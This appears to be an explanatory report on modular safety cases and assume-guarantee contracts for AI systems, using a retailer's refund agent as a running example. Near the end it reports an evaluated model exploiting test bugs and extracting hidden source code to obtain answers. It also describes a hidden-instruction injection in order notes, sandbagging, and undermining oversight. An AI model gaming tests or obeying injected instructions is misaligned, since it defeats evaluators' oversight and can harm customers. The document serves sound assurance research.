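# Modular safety arguments for AI systems built from foundation models, scaffolds and safeguards

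## Safety cases, modules and contracts: the background

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear operators, railways and aircraft makers have long written them, and since 2024 AI companies and government institutes have been trying to write them for AI systems. An AI product rarely comes from a single firm. One company trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on. A second connects that model to its own data and software and offers the result to customers, often using services from a third. A modular safety case is divided along the same lines. Each firm argues for the part it controls and states what it promises about that part and what it needs from the others.

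### Claims, arguments and evidence

The main claim of a safety case concerns an outcome, namely that the risk is low enough. It isn't sufficient to claim that the builders followed a standard or ran the best available tests, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). An argument connects the claim to the evidence, and a statement of context fixes the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers start from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to talk them out of it. A toy case for a wheel loader, a construction machine whose lifting arm can raise itself to a preset position, might read:

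- Claim, in context: on this small loader, which sometimes drives on public roads, the arm will not raise itself at speed.
- Argument: the arm raises itself only on a command from the positioning software, and that software switches off above 10 km/h.
- Evidence: test results for the switch-off, and a record of the speed limit set in this machine.

A reviewer could accept both pieces of evidence and still reject the case because of a flaw in the second line. For example, a faulty valve could move the arm without any software command.

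Formal safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Elsewhere, safety mostly meant following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led engineers to doubt that the rules made anyone think through the safety of a whole plant. Interest in safety cases grew considerably after explosions and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform (McGeorge and Glomsrud, *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, 2025). Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Some critics think they create false assurance.

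Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024, when groups led by Buhl and Clymer published proposals and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as aviation's would be hard.

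Safety engineers have some reservations about this borrowing. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly argue, at release, that tests found nothing alarming. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of design decisions made over years, and that test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument. OpenAI's proposal answers some of this objection because it concerns training rather than release. However, a document written before a training run continues still falls far short of a case that begins with the first design and ends when the system is retired.

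### Why engineers split the case

A module is a part of a safety case that covers one part of the system and that a reviewer can assess by itself. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* gives the example of a complex military aircraft with separate cases for navigation, engine control and flight control. Separate teams can then work at the same time. A team can also rework its own module without others having to revise theirs, as long as the module still provides the guarantees they rely on. Bate and Kelly's *Architectural Considerations in the Certification of Modular Systems* describes the problem with a single undivided case for aircraft in which several functions share one computer. Such a case covers only one fixed configuration, so each new configuration needs a new case.

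McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian assurance firm DNV, tried to write an undivided safety case for the navigation of a self-steering ferry and gave up. The argument needed too many steps with too many dependencies among them, and responsibility was split among several companies that did not necessarily want to show each other the details. For AI, the second obstacle is probably the more serious one, because a model's provider guards its training data and test methods, and the firm that builds on the model may not be allowed to share its customer records.

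When a safety case is split into modules, hazards can be missed between them. Two teams may each assume that the other has dealt with a hazard, and if no module covers the interactions among parts, nobody examines them. Kelly therefore insists that at least one element of the case must argue about the interactions. Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical of splitting. They object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", arguing that the steps in making a model depend on one another and that the strength of a safety case is that it looks at the whole. They are criticising division by training stage, which is one of several competing ways to divide an AI safety case, but the worry applies to any division that lacks the argument about interactions Kelly requires.

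### Contracts

What holds the modules together is a set of contracts. A contract has two halves: the guarantee, which states what one part of the system will do, and the assumption, which states what must be true of everything else for the guarantee to hold. McGeorge and Glomsrud write the contract for a guarantee $G_i$ as

$$K_i = (A_{ij}, G_i),$$

where the $A_{ij}$ are the assumptions behind that guarantee. The component satisfies the contract if $G_i$ holds whenever all the $A_{ij}$ hold. If even one assumption is false, the supplier has promised nothing, and the component may do anything at all without breach of contract.

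Discharging an assumption means showing that another module guarantees it. On the ferry, the motion planner's designers assume that it receives data on every obstacle, and the designers of the component that watches the surroundings guarantee predictions of obstacles' positions and sizes. McGeorge and Glomsrud test each match by asking whether the guarantee could be true while the assumption that rests on it is false. If so, either the supplier can improve the component until it satisfies the assumption, or the designers who rely on it can manage with a weaker guarantee, which usually means changing something elsewhere.

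A guarantee that satisfies one component's assumption still depends on assumptions of its own. The watching component, for example, assumes that only certain kinds of obstacle are found in those waters. If a kayak turns up in a harbour where the designers expected only ships, that assumption fails, and the planner steers on incomplete data even though the watching component has not broken its contract. The chain of assumptions and guarantees therefore has to continue until each assumption is either met by a guarantee that holds or becomes a condition for which a named person or firm takes responsibility.

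The same bookkeeping shows what to recheck after a change. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies contracts to AI agents and their tools, gives the example of a payment provider changing its access policy. Engineers follow the branches from that condition to the contracts whose proofs use it.

No contract can cover everything, and the best-known example comes from aviation. The US regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it assesses software only as part of a function in a particular aeroplane, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). In *Modular Certification* (2001), Rushby asked whether parts could be certified separately and tested the idea on Concorde's tyres. A tyre maker's contract would cover load, speed, grip and heat. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, and nobody would have listed the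 fuel tanks among the parts a tyre interacts with. Rushby concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible. He kept a narrower version for software on shared aircraft computers and added two requirements. The computer must isolate the programs from one another, so that a failed program can do harm only by sending bad data or doing its own job badly. Each contract must also state what a part still guarantees when its neighbours, or some of its own components, have failed.

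### A component built before its vehicle

Car makers buy many parts from suppliers who do not know which vehicles the parts will go into. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context", and the supplier develops it using assumptions about the vehicle. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues worked through a real example, the positioning software for a wheel loader's arm. They considered two hazards, unintended arm movement and leaks of high-pressure hydraulic oil, each in three situations, such as driving at high speed. From these they derived six safety requirements and wrote contracts to meet them.

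Under one contract, the software will switch itself off whenever the loader exceeds a speed limit, provided that the loader's builder sets that limit between 0 and 20 km/h. The supplier tested the switch-off without knowing the limit. One builder set it at 20 km/h for a giant machine that moves slowly inside closed building sites, and another set it at 10 km/h for a small, quicker machine that works partly among the public.

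A second contract, on precision, guarantees that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the recorded position, provided that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02, the hydraulics deviate by no more than 0.01, and the stored position adds no error. The software contributes another 0.01, so the worst-case error is 0.04. On the small loader, engineers met these assumptions with a better sensor and a code that detects corruption of the stored position. On the giant loader the assumptions did not hold, but nobody's safety there depended on exactly where the arm stopped. Šljivo and colleagues call the speed contract "strong" because it must hold in every vehicle, and the precision contract "weak" because it holds only in some.

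Suppliers list assumptions like these as conditions of use in a safety manual. The chip maker Microchip requires firms that put some of its devices into cars to meet every condition on its list. Microchip's *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements* include capacitors on each power supply, properly terminated clock signals, and a connection to a processor that reads the chip's status. A firm that departs from a condition must show that its alternative works about as well or that the condition is irrelevant to its product. If it can show neither, it must estimate how much the failure rate rises. If it does none of this, the failure analysis that came with the chip is no longer valid for its product.

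### The parts of a deployed AI system

In a typical AI system, an input filter, usually a smaller model, first reads the user's message and blocks it if the user appears to be seeking, say, help with a weapon. Messages that pass go to the main model, which its makers have normally trained to refuse some requests as well. An output filter then checks the model's answer. Filters, refusal training and account bans are all safeguards, measures that keep users from obtaining dangerous help. The provider, the firm that trained the model and offers it to others, usually runs the model and both filters. A customer may add its own filters, and a firm that downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, must supply all the filters itself.

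The answer next goes to the scaffold, the software that makes the model an agent by giving it memory, tools and repeated steps. If the answer contains an instruction to use a tool, such as querying a database, the scaffold runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final reply, so one user message can run the model many times. Only some systems also pass tool results through the input filter, and each side may assume the other has settled whether this happens. The scaffold normally belongs to the integrator, the firm that builds a system on a model it did not train. The integrator also owns some of the tools, while others belong to outside companies such as payment processors.

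The last part of the system is the people who respond to alerts. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case in which an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff. A system with two owners may have two such groups, one at the provider looking for accounts that misuse the model and one at the integrator looking for odd transactions, with neither able to see the other's alerts.

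In a hypothetical deployment, a retailer rents a frontier model from its provider and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on records of past customer support chats. The retailer gives the resulting agent one tool to look up orders and another to issue refunds, and lets anonymous customers use the agent on its website. The provider supplied the model and its filters but knows nothing about the refund tool, while the retailer wrote the scaffold but has never seen the provider's training data.

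### A component without a specification

Like the builder of the small wheel loader, the retailer has bought a component and must make the system around it safe. The loader's builder had a specification to work from, because someone had listed the hazards and situations, derived requirements from them and tested the software against those requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual order of work in critical systems: engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements cover the hazards, all before they specify and verify the system itself. AI in general is hard to specify and verify because nobody knows in detail how a learned model works. With a foundation model, the earlier steps are also hard, because its makers intend it for a wide range of applications and do not know the environment.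 The application's developers, here the retailer, must therefore do those steps.

Critical systems also tend to go wrong at these steps. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements; the failures all lay in checking that the requirements covered the hazards. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

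A supplier can sometimes guess what its customers will need to claim. Kelly's example is a vendor of operating systems for safety-critical machines. The vendor can foresee that every buyer will want to show that one program cannot corrupt another's memory, so it can prepare that part of the argument in advance. Vendors who skip this work sell a bundle of raw evidence instead, which Kelly compares to handing a house buyer a pile of building materials. The provider of the retailer's model has plenty of evidence from tests of how the model behaved on tasks that the testers chose. Those tasks may not have included refunds, and the tests were run before the version fine-tuned on support chats existed. The testers also could not have drawn a fair sample of the ways customers will use the model, because no complete list of those uses exists. Bloomfield and Rushby leave open which general claims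 about a foundation model would be most valuable to the people who build on it.

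## Ways of dividing the safety case

Which claims about a model are useful depends on where the safety case is divided into modules. The published proposals divide it in different places, so the retailer with the refund agent would learn different things from its provider under each one.

### Before and after someone chooses an application

The simplest division is between safety work done before anyone has chosen an application and work done afterwards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls these upstream and downstream safety. Upstream, a model's developer tests what the model can do in general, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards where the results are worrying. Downstream, engineers start from a particular use, list its hazards, and trace each hazard back to the faults that could cause it. A humanoid robot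 in a care home touches frail people who move unpredictably, so its builders must limit its force. In a factory, the same robot mostly endangers maintenance staff, and the main precaution may be a way for them to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

The two halves also use different measures. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while tests of AI models have found that attempts to get around their safeguards succeed tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how bad that success rate is without knowing the context. A customer who tricks the retailer's agent into writing a rude poem does little harm, but a trick that works equally often and produces a refund is a serious problem.

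McDermid and colleagues would like the upstream half to provide information about the general ways a model fails, which they call "deviation classes". One of these is distributional shift, in which a model receives data unlike its training data. Downstream engineers would then work out what that means for their own product. If a self-driving car moved from France to Germany, for example, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look the same mean the same, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

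Engineers already conduct such inquiries using HAZOP (hazard and operability study), applying guidewords such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" to each flow in a system. For the retailer, these would suggest an owed refund that is never made, a refund that nobody is owed, one that is too large, and one that goes to the wrong person. If the provider had reported that its model tends to give way when users insist, the retailer would know to worry most about refunds that nobody is owed.

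Information of this kind would be more useful to the retailer than a capability score, because it can link a way of failing to a hazard. However, McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. The main difficulty they identify is that a deviation is a departure from intended behaviour, and a general-purpose model has no narrow function to depart from. They are also wary of analysing parts out of context, as the wheel loader's supplier did. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars. A car maker might fit a motor to every wheel, use motors only at the rear, or put one on the back axle and one at each front wheel. Covering all these arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car, even though the engineers could at least list them.

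The upstream half would also need to include some information about how the provider made the model. Suppose the retailer uses a second model to check the first one's refunds. McDermid and colleagues note that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. A customer who fools one may well fool both. The shared limitation would be a common cause, a single fault that makes several supposedly separate protections fail together, and the retailer cannot look for it unless the provider says what the models share.

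*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from Habli and McDermid's group at the University of York, has since built the upstream and downstream halves into a template of four linked modules. The top module contains the argument that the deployment is ethically acceptable, with safety as one principle among several. Below it, a system module covers the hazards of the system as a whole. Of the other two modules, one covers models trained for a specific purpose and the other covers general-purpose models. An optional link joins these two when a specific model is built on a general one, as the retailer's fine-tuned model is.

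Safety requirements pass down from the system module to the module for a specific model. In one example, an AI system recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change of dose can seriously harm the patient. The system recommended such a change in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The developers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, and the figure fell to 8%. A system module can also set weaker requirements for a model if another component limits the risk. For example, if a monitor on a drone caps sudden changes of direction, developers need to show less about the AI component that stabilises the flight.

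The sepsis team could add a term to the training objective to address a bedside hazard because the people who knew about the hazard could also retrain the model. The retailer can do this in its own fine-tuning, but it cannot impose requirements on the provider's original training. The template's module for general-purpose models starts from a different claim, that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, which is supported one capability at a time. That argument includes no requirements from particular applications. The template is therefore least developed at the boundary between the retailer and its provider, and a developer would still have to fill in the modules.

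### Capabilities in one report, safeguards in another

Within the provider's own work, OpenAI separates what a model can do from what keeps people from misusing it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, provides for separate capabilities and safeguards reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards that a capability requires. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. A finding about capability thus links the two parts, because it determines how much the safeguards have to achieve.

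Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards, show why it is attractive to separate the argument about a model from the argument about its safeguards. With two undivided safety cases, Anthropic would have to argue about the same capabilities twice and revise both cases whenever it learned something new about the model. With separate modules, it could write one argument about what the model can do and connect it to two arguments about safeguards. Each safeguards argument would need its own account of the users, because lighter safeguards are defensible only if something else, such as a limit on who gets access, makes up for the missing ones.

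The shared module would have to describe the model without either product's safeguards, or it would cover only one product. The products could also share it only while they use the same model. If Anthropic made one more permissive through further training, their weights would differ, and someone would need to check whether the argument about capabilities still covered both.

A pair of reports like OpenAI's would settle rather little for the retailer. According to The Decoder, the framework treats a capability as relevant to risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. A stream of wrongly paid refunds is plausible and measurable but hardly novel, and the retailer may be able to get the money back. The retailer could learn from the reports that its customers are unlikely to obtain help with a weapon, but it would still have to do its own work on refunds.

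The framework is also changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company regarded its safety rules as outdated and was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's September proposal on training sorts the practices into three kinds of protection: alignment training, which shapes how the model behaves; containment, which limits what it can reach; and monitoring. Those protections apply to the developer's own training runs, so a guarantee about them would give the retailer little information about a model already answering its customers.

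### Dividing by kind of argument

A researcher could also divide a safety case by its reasoning, rather than by parts or firms. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types, and made reusable templates from them. Someone writing a safety case picks a type of claim, a type of argument that suits it and the evidence that argument needs, then joins several of these chains together. One chain might cover the architecture's robustness, another the safeguards against misuse, and another the remaining risk.

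Their distinction between "intrinsic" and "control-based" claims is especially useful for a system with two owners. A claim that a system will not do something may be intrinsic, resting on how the model itself behaves, or control-based, resting on something around the model. If the provider has trained the model to refuse a request, the claim is intrinsic. If a filter blocks the same request, the claim is control-based, even though the user sees a refusal either way. The retailer needs to know which kind of claim it is, because further training could undo an intrinsic claim and a change to the filters could undo a control-based one.

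Lee and colleagues also write the assumptions into the claim. They might claim, for example, that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources, which already provides half of a contract. They insist on such detail because many of the studies they reviewed claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without saying how well anyone had assured the baseline. Many did not say how independent or recent their evidence was, and at most a tenth connected their claims to monitoring after release. Each template therefore has to include any comparison or threshold it relies on, the standard its evidence must meet, and the events that require a new check. Listing these events matters a good deal to an integrator, since a provider may change its model without notice.

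The weak point is how the chains are joined. In one template, an author argues that every layer, such as data validation, model robustness and human oversight, meets its own criteria, and that together they make the system safe. The second claim does not follow from the first, because the layers can affect one another. For example, human reviewers may catch most errors only while errors are rare, in which case a less robust model would also weaken the oversight. Kelly requires an argument about such interactions, which a template for a single chain cannot supply. Lee and colleagues warn that prompts, tools and users' ways of working shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from the surrounding system. Their templates help people write modules, but do not establish whether a firm could sign off one module separately.

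### Dividing by when a check becomes possible

An agent makes a plan, meets the world and acts, and more information arrives at each step. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, draw their boundaries at the points where it arrives. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, see how the residents are, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. Three layers then check what the robot does:

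- The user layer compares the plan with the instruction and the home's rules before the robot has observed anything. It would block a route through a bathroom with the robot's cameras on.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to check that conditions are among those for which engineers have certified the robot. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
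- The functional layer controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and it limits the force of the arm when the robot hands over a glass of water.

What crosses each boundary is a guarantee that discharges the next layer's assumption. With $U$, $O$ and $F$ for the three layers,

$$G_U \Rightarrow A_O, \qquad G_O \Rightarrow A_F.$$

For instance, the functional layer guarantees no collisions if conditions are within the certified range and the robot keeps to the speed limit, and the operational layer guarantees both. Layers report problems in the opposite direction. If somebody has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer sends up a new map of the obstacles, and the user layer can produce a new plan. The guarantees are probabilistic, and Bensalem and colleagues give formulas for combining them.

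Their case against a single layer begins with what is known at each stage. Let $I_U$ be the instruction, the rules and the user's role. Adding sensor data gives $I_O$, and adding the robot's movement as it unfolds gives $I_F$, so that

$$I_U \subsetneq I_O \subsetneq I_F.$$

Two runs can have the same instruction and the same plan, but in one Room 15 is free and in the other a procedure is under way there. A check that uses only $I_U$ must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them, however well it is designed. The same reasoning applies one step later, because two runs with the same plan in the same surroundings can differ in whether the robot hits someone. The argument assumes only that the robot sometimes meets conditions outside the certified range and sometimes goes wrong within it.

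The argument so far shows that an early check isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out a single late check, since $I_F$ contains everything in $I_U$. To rule that out, Bensalem and colleagues also require the system to establish that a plan is authorised before starting to carry it out, because physical actions generally cannot be undone in time. They object to merging the operational and functional layers as well, because the verdict on whether conditions are acceptable would then shift with every small movement, and the controller would have no fixed assumption to work from. If a single component checks the instruction, then the surroundings, then the movement, they count it as three layers with hidden boundaries.

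They concede that a single layer is logically possible under some definitions. Their conclusion depends on actions being irreversible and on outsiders being able to inspect each intermediate result. Both conditions are reasonable for a robot among frail people. Their evidence from existing agents adds less support. They cite a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents scored above 60% for safety, with scores of 68.4% for content safety and 30.4% for behavioural safety. They rightly call this consistent with their argument but not proof of it, because poor scores for existing agents do not show that three layers would do better.

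### From robots to software agents

The step about information also applies to the retailer's agent. Suppose two customers send the same message asking for a refund, and the agent makes the same plan for each. One customer's parcel never arrived, while the other has already been refunded. Nobody can distinguish these cases using only the message and the refund policy, so the agent has to check the order records. A series of refunds is the counterpart to the robot's movement. Twenty refunds to one account may each be under the limit but add up to fraud, and that pattern does not exist until the agent has made several of them.

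Irreversibility applies only partly to software agents. A robot's movement does not exist until the robot moves, but software can prepare an action without completing it. The retailer could have its agent queue refunds and pay them at the end of the day, after one program had examined the messages, the order records and the whole series of refunds together. Because no money would have moved before this check, it could replace all three layers for refunds. A queue would not help if the agent told one customer another's address, because the disclosure could not be undone. The number of layers a software agent needs therefore depends on which of its actions are immediately irreversible, and its designers can reduce the number of such actions.

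The order of the layers is also less secure for a software agent. The robot had a complete plan before it looked at anything, but a software agent usually plans as it reads. It looks up an order, then uses the result to decide what to do next. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the order notes, the plan may change after the user layer has approved it. The robot's design calls for a new plan when a lower layer reports a violation or failure, but a hidden instruction might not cause either. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in systems of several agents, where their user layer provides assurance for a human's instruction but not for messages from other agents. The retailer would have to repeat the authorisation check after every tool result. It would also need new methods for the functional layer, because engineers use equations of motion to limit a robot's movements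 and refunds have no such equations.

The larger limitation for a modular safety case is that the layers do not follow the division between firms. Bensalem and colleagues treat the model as a fixed black box and leave out safety measures that retrain it. The layers could all belong to the retailer, in which case no contract would bind the provider. If the provider replaced the model, the retailer could keep the structure of its contracts but would have to remeasure how often each guarantee holds.

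Their contracts are written out, but for a hypothetical robot. None of the works discussed here presents a finished safety case for a frontier AI system with an explicit contract at each boundary. Habli and colleagues report that frontier companies, most notably Anthropic, have started to publish preliminary safety cases, but they say research on such arguments is at an early stage and has not yet been independently scrutinised. They call for case studies of actual systems. Lee and colleagues, whose search ended in August 2025, also found that the construction of AI safety cases was "at a formative stage", with too few reusable layers for people to combine the pieces easily.

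### Whether safety can belong to a model

A more basic objection to any division that gives the model its own module is that safety is a property of systems in use, not of models, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024. Safety engineers have similar grounds for doubt, since they write every safety case for a particular use and setting.

Even the dangerous capabilities that developers test for depend partly on context. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that would significantly help a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. Habli and colleagues observe that this type of harm also requires a person with hostile intentions and the necessary resources, so the model cannot cause it alone. Feakins and colleagues raise the related problem of deciding when a hazard becomes a hazardous event. Engineers agree that giving a system a badly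 specified goal is a hazard, but testing the model cannot determine whether the hazardous event occurs only when the damage reaches billions of dollars or once someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths.

Feakins and colleagues accept some divisions. In their own example, they argue separately about two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims). They then divide the controls into those applied during development, at deployment and afterwards. All of these branches support one claim about one system. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to a module that a provider signs off alone, before the rest of the system exists.

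A defender of modules can accept that "this model is safe" is a bad claim and make a conditional one instead. A tyre maker, for example, can promise that a tyre will bear a certain load at a given pressure without calling the tyre safe. Habli and colleagues take much the same view of models. They want developers to ensure, with high confidence, that a model does not exhibit behaviours that are worrying in any context, such as hiding abilities during testing or undermining human oversight. Developers would do this without labelling the model safe or unsafe, and would assess the risk as soon as the context is known.

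This reply is logically sound, since a part can satisfy its contract whatever system it belongs to. But the contract is useful only if the retailer can check its assumption and its guarantee is relevant to one of the retailer's hazards. The objection becomes strong again when the assumption has to specify so many prompts, tools and users that it describes a single deployment. The claim might still be true, but the provider could make it only after the retailer had built its agent.

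## What a model-level claim can guarantee

A provider that does not yet know its customers can still make four kinds of conditional claim about its model. It can claim that the model cannot do something, that the model can but will not, that a monitor would detect it if the model did, or that the model never learned it in training. The four kinds need different evidence, and different people rely on each.

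| Claim | Example | Evidence | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot break into well-protected systems. | Tests in which people try hard to make the model succeed | Whoever decides how strong the safeguards must be |
| Behaviour | The model will not pay out money without authority, though it could. | Trials in realistic settings, including attacks by testers | The integrator that gives the model tools |
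| Monitorability | A monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions will notice sabotage. | Trials with known misbehaviour, to count how much of it the monitor catches | The staff who respond to alerts |
| Training | The model never saw instructions for growing a certain virus. | Records of the training data and of what the provider removed | Mostly the provider, as support for an inability claim |

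*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) also discusses control-based arguments, which belong in the safeguards' own module. For a customer, inability is the most valuable of the four claims in the table because it holds whatever the user intends and even if every filter fails. However, providers of the strongest models are increasingly unable to make this claim.

### How an inability argument works

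In 2024 developers relied largely on inability arguments, whether they wrote them down or not. Goemans and colleagues wrote one out for cyberattacks, starting from a threat and ending with a test score:

1. The developer describes an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technically minded person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers start with the easiest routes to harm, since a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones.
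2. The developer defines help. Here the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled grade of attacker.
3. The developer picks proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, where a player has to break into a test system to find a hidden string. Experiments or expert estimates show how well apprentices and non-experts score without the model.
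4. Testers run the model on these tasks after trying to bring out its best performance with tools, better prompts and further training.
5. If the score stays below the apprentices' level, the developer concludes that the model cannot give the help defined in step 2.

Let $H$ mean that the model gives the non-expert real help and $P$ that it passes the proxy tasks. The developer observes $\neg P$ and wants to conclude $\neg H$, which is valid only if

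$$H \Rightarrow P.$$

Any model that could help with the real attack must also be able to pass the proxy task. This requirement fails if the task is harder than the attack, or if an attacker can succeed without the skill it tests. Goemans and colleagues also worry that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly, and that a government may have a private collection of software flaws that would train the model better than anything the testers have. Nobody can write a proxy task for entirely new kinds of attack, so for those Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release.

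An inability claim also needs an upper bound on what the model can do, but tests give only a lower bound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its evaluations as a lower bound because other prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out more capability. Developers can only narrow the gap by argument. They can show that extra elicitation had stopped helping, and they can set the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin. Buhl and colleagues sketched a similar argument from a list of capabilities that a model must not have, but did not claim that it would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

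### Writing the claim so that others can use it

A provider might summarise a successful argument of this kind as follows:

> The model does not give meaningful help with cyberattacks.

The retailer could not check this sentence, and would have no way of knowing when it had stopped being true. A usable version, with invented figures, might read:

A model-level claim can guarantee, for example, that release 4.1 of Model M (file fingerprint on record) and a variant trained not to refuse each solve fewer than 5% of the tasks in collection C, at 95% confidence. Collection C contains 2,000 exercises in finding and exploiting flaws in infrastructure software, and apprentices with internet search solve 30% of them. The provider drew 200 at random, and each version solved 4. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, including by cheating. The guarantee assumes that the model works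 alone in version 2.3 of the test software, with a command line and a debugger but no internet access, and uses at most 5 million tokens per attempt. It also assumes that nobody puts more effort into improving the model's performance than the provider's testers, three engineers who spent four weeks on prompts and further training. The guarantee expires on 31 March 2027, or sooner if a newly published technique raises the model's score on the practice tasks by five percentage points.

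Four successes in 200 is 2%, but a model with a true rate of about 4.5% would have four or fewer successes one time in twenty, so the provider can promise only "fewer than 5%". The assumption should state the elicitation effort because a more persistent user may get better results from the model. The longer version is also much narrower. For example, it doesn't cover a person and the model working together, and a provider that wanted to cover that would have to test it.

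The fingerprint matters because testers do not always get the model that customers get. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version errs on the safe side for an inability claim, but testing a weaker one would have been a serious problem. Tools matter just as much. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access", and the next integrator may supply those tools.

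A claim about fixed weights should still expire, because people get better at using the weights. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep watching public leaderboards for new elicitation techniques. The provider may also get new evidence. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity, and concluded that it did only after several more weeks of evidence. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Feakins and colleagues go further than an expiry date and expect a safety case to be maintained throughout its life.

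### A number without its scoring rule

The clause about cheating in the usable claim may look fussy, but it can change a result by more than a factor of twenty. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model before Astra. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR therefore scored the same runs in three ways:

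| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement, and even the ranking of models depends on which one is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

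The right rule for counting cheating depends on who will use the figure. The retailer wants to know whether the agent can finish a job properly, so it should count cheating as failure. An engineer designing a sealed test environment should count at least some of the cheating as success, because breaking into hidden files is a skill the environment has to withstand. If the provider passes on only "11.3 hours", the engineer will rely on a number that leaves out the relevant evidence. METR also suspects that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of the tasks affected how often Sol cheated, so the claim should include those too.

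METR's evaluation of an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is easier to reuse. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the risk low on the condition that nothing important had changed in what the model had access to, how OpenAI had built it, or what its training rewarded.

### Models that have outgrown the argument

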